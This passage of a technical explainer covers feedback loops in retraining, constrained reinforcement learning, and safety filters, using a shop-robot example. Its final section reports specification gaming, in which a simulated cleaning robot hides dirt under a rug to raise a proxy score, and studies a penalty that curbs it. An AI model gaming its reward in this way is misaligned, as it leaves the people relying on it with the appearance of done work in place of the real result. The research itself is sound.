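At 20 trips a day, the prediction is exactly right because 20 jars are out of place. Testing the prediction on new data would show no error, even though the robot causes half the mess it tidies.

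### When does retraining settle?

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied this problem for prediction tasks in general. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. They proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

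ε < c / β

The constant ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model's settings. If two models' settings differ by 1, the data they lead to differ by at most ε, measured by how much of the data must move, and how far, to turn one set into the other. The constant c, which must be above zero, is the smallest curvature of the loss (the error score that training minimises) as the model's settings vary. The constant β is the most that the slope of the loss can change when either the settings or the data change by 1.

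The proof starts with a change of 1 in the deployed model. This shifts the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βε. Since the curvature is at least c, the best new model moves by at most βε / c. If βε / c is below 1, every round brings the model closer to the stable model. For the tidying robot with a squared error, c and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1, which matches the table.

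Even when retraining converges, it can be slow. Removing 99% of the initial error takes seven rounds at ε = 0.5 but 90 rounds at ε = 0.95, or three months of nightly updates.

If the data change abruptly when the model changes, there may be no stable model. Suppose the planner refills a shelf early whenever it predicts a gap. The gap never appears, so the retrained planner predicts no gap and doesn't refill early. The gap returns, and the next retraining flips the prediction back. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which the model alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) confirms that if any of the theorem's three conditions fails, nothing guarantees convergence. A deep network's loss generally doesn't have a minimum curvature above zero, so the theorem doesn't cover most current planners.

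*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes the condition by showing that if a fixed share of the data doesn't respond to the model, only the rest counts towards the sensitivity. If 40% of the training data came from shelves the clumsy robot never visits, the feedback would fall from 1.2 to 0.72, and retraining would settle.

Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining converges for a wider range of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. Suppose each trip prevents 1.2 jars from slipping, so that ε is −1.2. With ordinary retraining, which uses only the latest round, the swings grow by 20% a round. Training equally on the last two rounds makes them shrink by about 23% a round. If ε is +1.2, the same averaging only slows the growth, from 20% to about 13% a round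 in the long run.

### A stable planner can be a bad one

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but a different model might perform better on the data that it would produce. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a prediction problem in which retraining always converges to the worst possible model. The formula for that problem can also describe a robot that improves with practice.

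Suppose the robot spends θ hours a day refilling shelves. Each hour is worth 0.8θ points because the robot improves with practice, but taking time from other jobs subtracts θ²/2 points. The value of a day is then 0.8θ² − 0.5θ² = 0.3θ², so more practice is always better. But the planner treats the robot's current skill as fixed. If the robot currently spends 10 hours a day on shelves, each hour is worth 8 points, and the planner chooses 8 hours because that maximizes 8θ − θ²/2.

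| Round | Hours of refilling | Actual value per day | Value predicted for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 32 |
| 1 | 8 | 19.2 | 20.5 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 12.3 | 13.1 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 7.9 | 8.4 |

Each update is predicted to produce a small gain but causes a large loss, because the robot gets less practice. The hours shrink towards zero, which is a stable outcome but has no value.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close when the feedback is weak. The distance between them is at most 2Lε / c, where L is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the data. If the robot can work at most 10 hours a day, this bound is 16 hours here, so it rules out nothing.

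Even the optimal model in this theory may not be what the owner wants, because it minimises prediction error. Suppose 60% of one kind of job and 40% of another would succeed if the planner treated them alike, and that predictions partly fulfil themselves. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues with these rates and a feedback strength of 0.2, the stable prediction for the easier kind is 62.5%, and that share succeeds. Predicting 66.7% overstates the success rate, which is then 63.3%, but gives a slightly lower squared error because it makes the outcomes more one-sided and so easier to predict.

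Miller and colleagues recommend first estimating how the data respond to the model, then taking that response into account when choosing the model. In the refilling example, the developers would have to vary the hours on purpose and wait for the robot's skill to change.

### When the policy changes both rewards and transitions

The refilling example goes beyond prediction because the planner chooses actions. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the theory to control by modeling how deploying a policy π changes both the reward, r_π, and the transition probabilities, P_π. For instance, a self-driving car may change how pedestrians and other drivers behave.

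A simple example has one state and two actions. It could describe a robot that spends a share θ of its time cleaning its gripper and the rest placing jars. Cleaning earns 0.5 − εθ points per step and placing jars earns 0.5 + εθ. When ε is 0.2, never cleaning is stable under retraining and earns 0.5 points per step. Cleaning a quarter of the time earns an average of 0.525, but retraining would shift the robot away from cleaning, because placing jars then earns 0.55 and cleaning only 0.45.

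In reinforcement learning, expected return also lacks the curvature of a squared prediction error, because it is a weighted sum of visit counts. A tiny change in the rewards can therefore reverse the whole policy. Suppose two robots each succeed at 80% of their jobs, but whichever one does all the jobs in a week runs hot and drops to 79% for that week. A planner that measures both rates each week and then gives every job to the better robot will switch robots every week forever.

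Mandal and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty, λ/2 times the sum of the squared visit counts, which favours spreading visits out. If x is one robot's share of the jobs, and its rate is 0.8 − 0.01x, maximising the average rate minus λ/2 × (x² + (1 − x)²) gives

x(t+1) − ½ = −(0.01 / λ) × (x(t) − ½)

as long as the share stays between 0 and 1. Retraining settles if λ is above 0.01, so the penalty has to outweigh the response. With λ at 0.02, a robot that starts with all the jobs gets 25% in the second week, 62.5% in the third and 43.8% in the fourth, and the share approaches 50%.

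Their general theorem requires the rewards and transitions to change by at most ε_r and ε_p for each unit of change in the visit counts. Retraining then converges if

λ > 12 S^{3/2} (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

where S is the number of states and γ the discount factor. With 10 states, γ at 0.9 and both sensitivities at only 0.01, λ must be about 2 million. If each state has four actions and each step earns at most 1 point, the penalty is then over 200,000 times the largest possible return, and the planner would practically ignore its reward. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a much smaller penalty may work in practice.

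The theorem's first version assumes that the developers know exactly how the environment has changed. A second version uses recorded attempts and weights each record by its new frequency divided by its recorded frequency, the same kind of correction as for the easy and hard jobs. This version assumes that the deployed policy has visited every situation the best policy for the changed environment would reach, and tried every action it would take. A planner that has stopped using one robot breaks this assumption if that robot is now the better choice.

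Mandal and colleagues tested the method only in a small simulated grid. One agent steered towards a goal, and another could override its moves but lost reward by doing so. When the second agent reacted very sharply to small changes in the first agent's policy, retraining didn't converge. With a milder reaction, it converged only if the penalty was large enough. Retraining also converged with small learning steps but diverged with large ones.

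Other researchers have extended this theory of control:

- Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, replace the table of separate states with a linear model, which can describe much larger problems.
- *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) covers environments that also depend on their own previous state, as a shop would if customers changed their habits slowly. The penalty it requires is comparable.
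- *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes the limit on sensitivity for some of its results by using a mixture of policies instead of a single one.

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method for finding the best policy instead of a stable one. In its simulation, with five states and four actions, an action's reward increases the more often the policy uses it. When the policy started by using all actions equally, retraining never changed it, because every action gave the same reward. A policy that always chose one action in each state would get four times as much reward per step. The paper's method, which takes the environment's response into account, improved on the starting policy.

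### Can retraining recover a weak signal?

A common worry is that strong feedback only amplifies a model's own behaviour. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, disputes this. Hardt, who also co-wrote *Performative Prediction*, assumes that the outcome has a part that doesn't depend on the model, which he calls the stable signal. He adds a penalty of δ times the squared prediction to the training loss, which changes the retraining equation to

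θ(t+1) = (μ + εθ(t)) / (1 + δ)

The loop converges if and only if |ε| < 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty makes it converge however strong the feedback is. Developers usually add such penalties, known as regularisation, for a different purpose, which is to stop a model from fitting noise.

Suppose customers displace 10 jars a day in aisle A and 5 in aisle B, and the clumsy robot works in both. The first version of the planner wrongly predicts 0 trips for aisle A and 40 for aisle B.

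| Round | Aisle A, no penalty | Aisle B, no penalty | Aisle A, δ = 0.5 | Aisle B, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 10 | 53 | 6.7 | 35.3 |
| 2 | 22 | 68.6 | 12.0 | 31.6 |
| 6 | 99.3 | 169.1 | 24.6 | 22.8 |
| 20 | 1,867 | 2,467 | 32.9 | 16.9 |

Without the penalty, the planner never corrects its first mistake, and aisle B always gets more trips. With the penalty, aisle A overtakes aisle B by round 6, and the predictions settle at 33.3 and 16.7, the same two-to-one ratio as the jars that customers displace.

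Only the ratio is right, though. At 33.3 trips a day in aisle A, 50 jars are out of place. Each trip displaces 1.2 jars and straightens one, so the owner would do better to cancel the trips. Hardt says that retraining recovers the ranking but not the level.

When only the ranking matters, developers can instead rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that this recovers the ranking however strong the positive feedback is, as long as the first version of the model isn't exactly opposed to the signal. If the model accounts for 90% of the outcome and the signal for 10%, the remaining error shrinks by about 10% a round.

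Hardt's results are proofs about prediction, with no experiments. Several of their assumptions matter for a planner. The outcome, or a suitable transformation of it, must depend linearly on the model's prediction. The stable signal can't be zero. Every option must remain in the data, so the theorem doesn't apply to the robot that never gets a third job. To preserve the ranking, the feedback must also be equally strong everywhere. If the robot displaces only 0.2 jars per trip in aisle A but 1.2 in aisle B, the predictions with the same penalty settle at 7.7 and 16.7, which is the wrong order.

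He also shows how to measure the feedback using three successive versions. With the penalty, the predictions for aisle A are 0, 6.7 and 12.0. The second change is 0.8 times the first, and multiplying this ratio by 1 + δ gives ε = 1.2. The developers could therefore discover the problem after two updates, if they have plenty of data and customers don't change their behaviour in the meantime.

Keeping old data can make recovery from errors much slower. Hardt considers a language model that learns from 10% fresh human text and 90% text by its latest version. After 44 rounds, its error falls to 1% of the initial value. If the developers keep all the old text and add the same mixture each round, the total number of rounds must grow about a thousandfold each time the error halves. A robot policy that only copied a growing log of its own attempts, with a few human demonstrations mixed in, would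 have the same problem.

### Logs that contain the model's own predictions

Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024) also study prediction in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, but their result is less hopeful. They repeatedly trained linear models on two artificial data sets of 2,000 items and replaced some recorded outcomes with the model's predictions plus random noise. They varied how often they made these replacements and how much noise they added.

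| Share of new records based on predictions | Noise, relative to the model's error | What happened to the measured errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | They shrank towards zero |
| 10% | 0.9 times | They stayed about the same |
| 100% | 3 times | They kept growing |

Nearly all the tested combinations led towards one of the two extremes. Errors near zero don't show that the model's predictions are accurate, because the model is only reproducing its own earlier predictions. A shop would get this result if its software filled in the planner's forecast whenever nobody counted a shelf. The forecast and the record would match even if the shelf were empty.

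This doesn't contradict Hardt's theorem, which requires a stable signal, because replacing every outcome with a prediction removes that signal. Whether a loop corrects itself depends on how much independent measurement is logged, and the weight sensor under the shelf would provide some.

The data a planner collects also depends on how the system turns predictions into decisions. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025), a thesis on automated decisions about people, separates the prediction from the decision rule and classifies the feedback loops that can form around them. It treats the whole pipeline as a dynamical system, in which a closed loop can also have desirable effects. In the shop, a rule that uses only robots with a predicted success rate above 70% produces no new data on a robot rated at 60%, while a rule that occasionally tries that robot produces some from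 the same predictions.

### Dispatch and robot fleets

The smallest of the fleets that trained on their own successes got worse. However, people chose the fleets' tasks, so this result is evidence about executors, not about a planner whose assignments decide which robots get practice.

Ride-hailing is closer to the planner's problem. In 2018, researchers at the Chinese company Didi Chuxing described a live dispatch system that learned from past trips the value of having a driver at a given place and time. The system used those values to match drivers with passengers, and its matches then became part of the trip records. Such a system can also change demand, because sending more drivers to a district shortens the wait there and may attract more passengers.

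Comparing two dispatch rules in one city at the same time can be misleading, because one rule can look better by taking the nearest drivers and leaving distant ones for the other. Running each rule across the whole city for alternating periods reduces this problem. To measure the tidying robot's feedback without retraining anything, the shop owner could similarly alternate between days with more trips and days with fewer. If 20 jars are out of place on days with 20 trips and 15 on days with 10 trips, each extra trip displaces half a jar on average.

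## What constraints and safety filters can and cannot correct

Developers who can't find the right price for a broken jar can set a limit on breakages instead. The usual mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost to each step alongside the reward. Training then looks for the policy π that

maximises J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J is the expected return, J_C the expected total cost and d the limit.

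Suppose the owner allows the restocking robot 12 failures an hour, between the slow policy's 8 and the fast policy's 24. If the robot uses the fast policy for a share x of each hour, it makes 32 + 4x good placements and 8 + 16x failures. The reward is highest at the largest permitted x, a quarter, which gives 33 good placements and 12 failures. If a failure costs the owner as much as a good placement brings in, that hour is worth 21 to her, compared with 12 under the fast policy and 24 under the slow one. The limit reduces the damage from the wrong reward but doesn't correct it. Training still uses up the whole allowance, because every extra failure comes with a little more reward.

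### A price that follows the violations

The most common way to enforce such a limit is the Lagrangian or multiplier method. The program maximises

good placements − λ × failures

and adjusts the multiplier λ after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + K_I × (failures − limit))

*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, describes λ as a learned penalty weight on violations. λ rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. In the shop, the right value of λ is 0.25, at which the fast and slow policies score the same.

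Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) that engineers call this rule integral control. The penalty weight is a running sum of past violations, so it reacts late. Suppose the weight rises by 0.02 for each failure above the limit and falls by 0.02 for each failure below it, and a night of training lowers the failure rate by 50 an hour for each point by which the weight exceeds 0.25. The last column adds a correction explained below.

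| Night | Price, integral only | Failures per hour, integral only | Failures per hour, with a proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 8 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 12 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 16 | 12.9 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 16 | 11.8 |

On night 1 the robot is exactly at the limit, but the penalty weight is still 0.33 because the earlier violations remain in the sum. Training therefore keeps cutting failures, down to 8 an hour. The weight falls only after that, and it falls too far, so failures climb back to 16. This cycle repeats every six nights. Failures average 12 an hour over the cycle, so the robot meets the limit on average but exceeds it on a third of the nights.

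The proportional term adds K_P × (failures − limit) to the penalty weight. It falls to zero when failures return to the limit, so it doesn't carry old violations forward. With K_P at 0.01, the swings shrink by about 29% a night. Above 0.03, the term is too strong and makes them grow.

Stooke and colleagues explain the effect with an equation for a spring. Let x be one setting of the policy, f(x) the quantity that training would minimise without a limit, and g(x) the cost above the limit. Then

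dx/dt = −f′(x) − λg′(x) and dλ/dt = αg(x)

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

d²x/dt² + A × dx/dt + αg(x)g′(x) = 0, where A = f″(x) + λg″(x)

This has the same form as the equation for a weight on a spring, with A as the friction. In the shop, reward and failures both change linearly with x, so A is zero and the swings never fade. Adding a proportional term of strength β increases the friction to A + βg′(x)².

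A derivative term raises the penalty per failure by K_D times any increase in failures since the last measurement. On night 4 of the integral-only run, failures rise from 8 to 12. This puts the robot exactly at the limit, so neither the proportional nor the integral term raises the penalty. A derivative term with K_D at 0.02 would add 0.08, bringing the penalty to 0.25 and stopping the rise in failures before the robot exceeds the limit. Together the three terms form a PID controller, a standard engineering design.

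### What the damping achieved

Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves toward a goal among randomly placed hazards. The robots ranged from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. With the plain multiplier, the cost oscillated or overshot in most of the environments. In one task with the four-legged robot, a proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillations at all four cost limits tested, from 50 to 200. Across four environments, with four runs per setting, the proportional term reduced the total violation during training whenever the integral gain K_I was below 0.1.

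Raising K_I also made the cost oscillations smaller. This seems to contradict *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a later version of the benchmark, which warns that a high multiplier learning rate causes excessive oscillation. Part of the explanation may be that different quantities oscillate. In the tests by Stooke and colleagues, the cost was steady at a K_I of 0.1, but the multiplier jumped between its extremes and the robot earned less reward.

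Later comparisons are less favourable to PID. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the plain multiplier on eight simulated tasks, with ten training runs for each setting, and found neither consistently better. On one navigation task with a cost limit of 10, the average cost was 9.1 with the plain multiplier and 27.5 with PID. On a pushing task with a cost limit of 25, PID had a lower cost and a higher return. However, Spoor and colleagues set the proportional and integral gains to 0.0001 and left out the derivative term. Stooke and colleagues had used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1, so the later test probably included very little damping.

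*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added an observer, which estimates how much of the change in cost comes from outside disturbances and corrects for it. The method also tightens the limit gradually at the start. The table shows how often the simulated robots exceeded the limit during training with two standard learning methods, PPO and DDPG.

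| Task and learning method (simulation) | Plain multiplier | PID | With observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object, PPO | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| Driving to a goal, PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| Driving to a goal, DDPG | 71% | 72% | 68% |

The PPO results varied by 11 to 25 percentage points between runs, and the DDPG result hardly improved. Even the best of these systems exceeded its limit during more than 40% of training.

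The gains are also harder to choose when there are several limits, such as those on breakages, noise and battery use. *LOCU* (2026) found that in such cases PID multipliers followed the limits fairly steadily only in a narrow range of settings.

### When the price moves faster than the policy

Proofs that the multiplier method converges usually assume that the price changes much more slowly than the policy. But Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, checked three widely used code libraries and found that their default step size for the price was 117 to 167 times the one for the policy. A practical reason for the larger step size is that a slow price leaves the limit exceeded for a long time.

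The fast-adjusting penalty can cause a new kind of oscillation when conditions change in a regular cycle. In the shop, hurrying might break more jars at noon, when the aisles are full. The penalty responds to the latest count of breakages, while the policy relies on a learned estimate averaged over many days. The mismatch between them recurs at regular intervals, which can amplify the oscillation.

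Baelde tested this on a one-step simulated task in which the effect of an action on cost rose and fell by 40%. When the step size for the penalty weight was about 100 times the policy's, the weight locked into an oscillation in 29 of 50 runs. Giving the policy's cost estimate the current phase of the cycle prevented the oscillation in every run. PID control reduced the count to 2 of 50 but recovered only a fifth to a quarter of the lost reward where the oscillation was strongest. The average cost stayed within the limit throughout, so a developer who checked only that average would have missed the problem. The result from this tiny task shows a possible mechanism but not how often it affects robots.

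### A limit on the average allows rare disasters

A robot that breaks one jar every day and a robot that breaks 365 jars once a year by knocking over a display have the same daily average, so both meet a limit on the average of one jar a day.

*Saute RL* (2022) reports figures for such rare events in a simulation where a car has to reach goals without touching hazards. Its method adds the remaining allowance to the state, so the policy can take fewer risks as the allowance runs out.

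| Method (simulation, during training) | Average cost | Cost exceeded in 10% of attempts | Cost exceeded in 1% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| Plain multiplier | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID multiplier | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

PID had a lower average than the plain multiplier, but its worst 1% of attempts were worse. Sauté did far better with only slightly less task reward. Its average of 0.22 must still have come from at most 1% of attempts, so those attempts averaged at least 22 each. Where a single event is unacceptable, such as a robot hitting a customer, developers need a rule that applies at every moment.

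### A filter that caps the speed

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. It passes safe commands through unchanged and replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge. The filter enforces

dh/dt ≥ −αh

so the closer the robot is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach.

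Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person who is standing still. The margin h is the distance minus 0.5 metres, and with α at 1 per second, the approach speed in metres per second may not exceed the margin in metres. The cap is therefore 1 metre per second at a distance of 1.5 metres and 0.2 at 0.7 metres. If the policy commands 0.8 metres per second, the filter allows it at the first distance and cuts it to 0.2 at the second. If the robot starts at 1.5 metres and always moves at the cap, its margin shrinks from 1 metre to 37 centimetres after one second and 5 centimetres after three, but never reaches zero.

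The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The model has to be correct. If the person walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, a robot at 0.7 metres has to back away at 0.8. A filter that assumes the person is standing still would let the robot move forward, and the margin would be gone in 0.17 seconds.
- The sensors have to be accurate. If they overstate the distance by 10 centimetres, the robot can come within 40 centimetres of the person.
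- The measurements have to be recent. A robot that sets its speed from an old margin follows the same equation as the warehouse queues. With ten updates a second the gain is 0.1, and the robot avoids overshooting only if the measurements are at most three updates old.
- The brakes have to be strong enough. Following the cap from 1 metre per second requires braking at 1 metre per second squared. A robot that manages only 0.4 needs 1.25 metres to stop, so it would end up 25 centimetres from the person.

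More elaborate filters account for speed and braking, but they can't prevent a safety violation when a robot is already going too fast to stop in time. In that situation, the filter in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) allows a violation but keeps it as small as possible.

A safety filter doesn't prevent every accident even when its model is correct. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) put a filter behind vision-language-action models in simulation and used an exact simulator to predict the results of their movements. Safety improved in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. In one combination, safety rose from 40.4% to 63.4%, so more than a third of the attempts were still unsafe.

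### Robots that stay safe and get nowhere

A filter is also part of the feedback loop and can disrupt it. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that adding a filter to a stable controller can produce endless cycles, unbounded movement or a resting point in the wrong place. If a customer stands exactly between the robot and the shelf, the nearest safe command is to go forward more slowly. The robot slows to a stop half a metre from the customer and waits there, although it could have driven round. Chen and colleagues tune the controller and the filter together to remove such resting points, but their method covers only linear systems, and they tested it only in numerical experiments.

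*Winning a Won Game*, a September 2026 paper, describes a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot that has to jump a 25-centimetre gap. In simulation, a filter that only avoided failure rarely let the robot complete the jump. A filter that also required it to reach the other side often got it across but left it liable to fall on landing. The paper's filter required a safe crossing, a safe landing and continued safety afterwards, and succeeded much more often over 1,000 simulated attempts. The researchers then demonstrated the jump on the real robot.

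For the shop planner, the filter is part of the executor. With α lowered from 1 to 0.5, a robot needs 3.2 seconds instead of 1.6 to go from 1.5 to 0.7 metres. The planner's old records of how long tasks take near customers would then be wrong.

### Policies that depend on their filter

A policy that trains behind a filter may never learn to be safe. When the robot is 0.7 metres from a person, the filter reduces requested speeds of 0.5, 1 and 2 metres per second to 0.2. All three requests earn the same reward, so training does not favour the slowest. The filter also prevents near-collisions, so the policy gets no practice at escaping from them.

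Gadipudi and colleagues measured this with simulated teams of robots crossing an arena. They trained each policy on three robots, then tested it without the filter and also on 16 robots.

| Training behind the filter (simulation) | Attempts with a collision, 3 robots | Attempts with a collision, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 98.3% | 100% |
| Learning only from the corrected actions | 8.0% | 100% |
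| Standard method, plus copying the filter | 0% | 13% |
| Corrected actions, plus copying the filter | 0% | 7% |
| Copying the filter only | 0% | 2% |

"Copying the filter" means the program generates near-collisions, calculates what the filter would do in each, and trains the policy to do the same. This made the biggest difference. In tests with 16 robots, the policy that only copied the filter had the fewest collisions, but 92.6% of its robots reached their goals, compared with 99.6% for the combined method.

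The team also proved a limit on the damage from imperfect copying. For a robot whose speed the policy sets directly, if the policy never exceeds the filter's cap by more than v, the margin never falls below −v/α. In the shop example, a policy that exceeds the cap by at most 0.1 metres per second could never bring the robot closer than 40 centimetres. The errors don't add up over time, because a robot that has come too close has a lower cap.

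They then flew the policies without a filter on small Crazyflie drones, three or five at a time. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without touching anything. This is good evidence that the training carries over to hardware, but 18 flights are too few to rule out a failure rate of one in four. The drones also got the position of every object from an external motion-capture system, while a shop robot would have to work that out from its own cameras.

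Removing the filter saves computing time. The filter took 16.9 milliseconds to check 20 robots together, a third of the time available for each command, while the learned policy took 0.6 milliseconds per robot. Developers with enough computing power can leave the filter on, and *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) argues that the policy's dependence on it is then harmless. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained and used with the same filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety rules. In experiments in *FAITH* (2026), the robot earned less reward when its policy hadn't trained through the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also calls it critical to use the same filter in training and in operation, because the policy learns to avoid actions that the filter would override.

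The disagreement is therefore mostly about what happens when the filter fails. If a dirty sensor stops the filter from detecting people, a policy that always relied on it may drive straight at them. A shop could keep the filter and also train the policy to copy it, so that neither is the only protection.

### Dirt under the rug

A filter that keeps the robot half a metre from every customer won't stop it from putting the wrong brand on the shelf. A constraint against stocking the wrong brand could help, but only if the system can recognise the mistake. A constraint can also be as faulty as the reward, for example if it doesn't count breakages in the stockroom.

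*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) studies a case in which the designer knows every way the proxy differs from the true objective. A simulated robot moves on a grid of 25 squares with four pieces of dirt and one bin. The proxy counts the squares that don't look dirty, so covering dirt with a rug scores the same as picking it up. The true objective counts only dirt delivered to the bin. A robot trained on the proxy for 500 episodes delivered no dirt and covered two pieces.

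Osei then added a cost of 1 for each piece that the robot covered or was still carrying at the end. The robot can carry only one piece at a time, so every piece that raises the proxy ends up covered, delivered or still in its grip. For the change in the proxy over an episode, this gives

proxy = true + cost

If developers could enforce a hard cap of K on the cost, the true score would be at least the proxy score minus K. Osei instead subtracted a fixed 2 points per unit of cost, and didn't test a hard cap or an adjustable penalty. Covering a piece then earned 1 − 2 = −1 points. After 800 episodes, the robot no longer covered anything and delivered two of the four pieces.

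The penalty may not explain all of the improvement. The second robot also trained for longer, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true score fell back towards that of the first robot. The results come from a single layout, and some of them conflict. The paper says that the second robot abandoned no dirt, but its final tally has a cost of 1 with nothing covered, which means the robot was still holding a piece. The first robot's proxy score of 23 implies three cleared squares, but its tally lists two.

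The experiment shows that a program can find a loophole without help, and it is consistent with a penalty aimed at a known loophole helping to close it. It can't show that designers will know the loopholes in a real shop. The equation holds only because the grid allows no other way to make dirt disappear. If the robot could also push dirt behind the bin, out of the sensor's view, the proxy would rise while the true score and the cost both stayed at zero.
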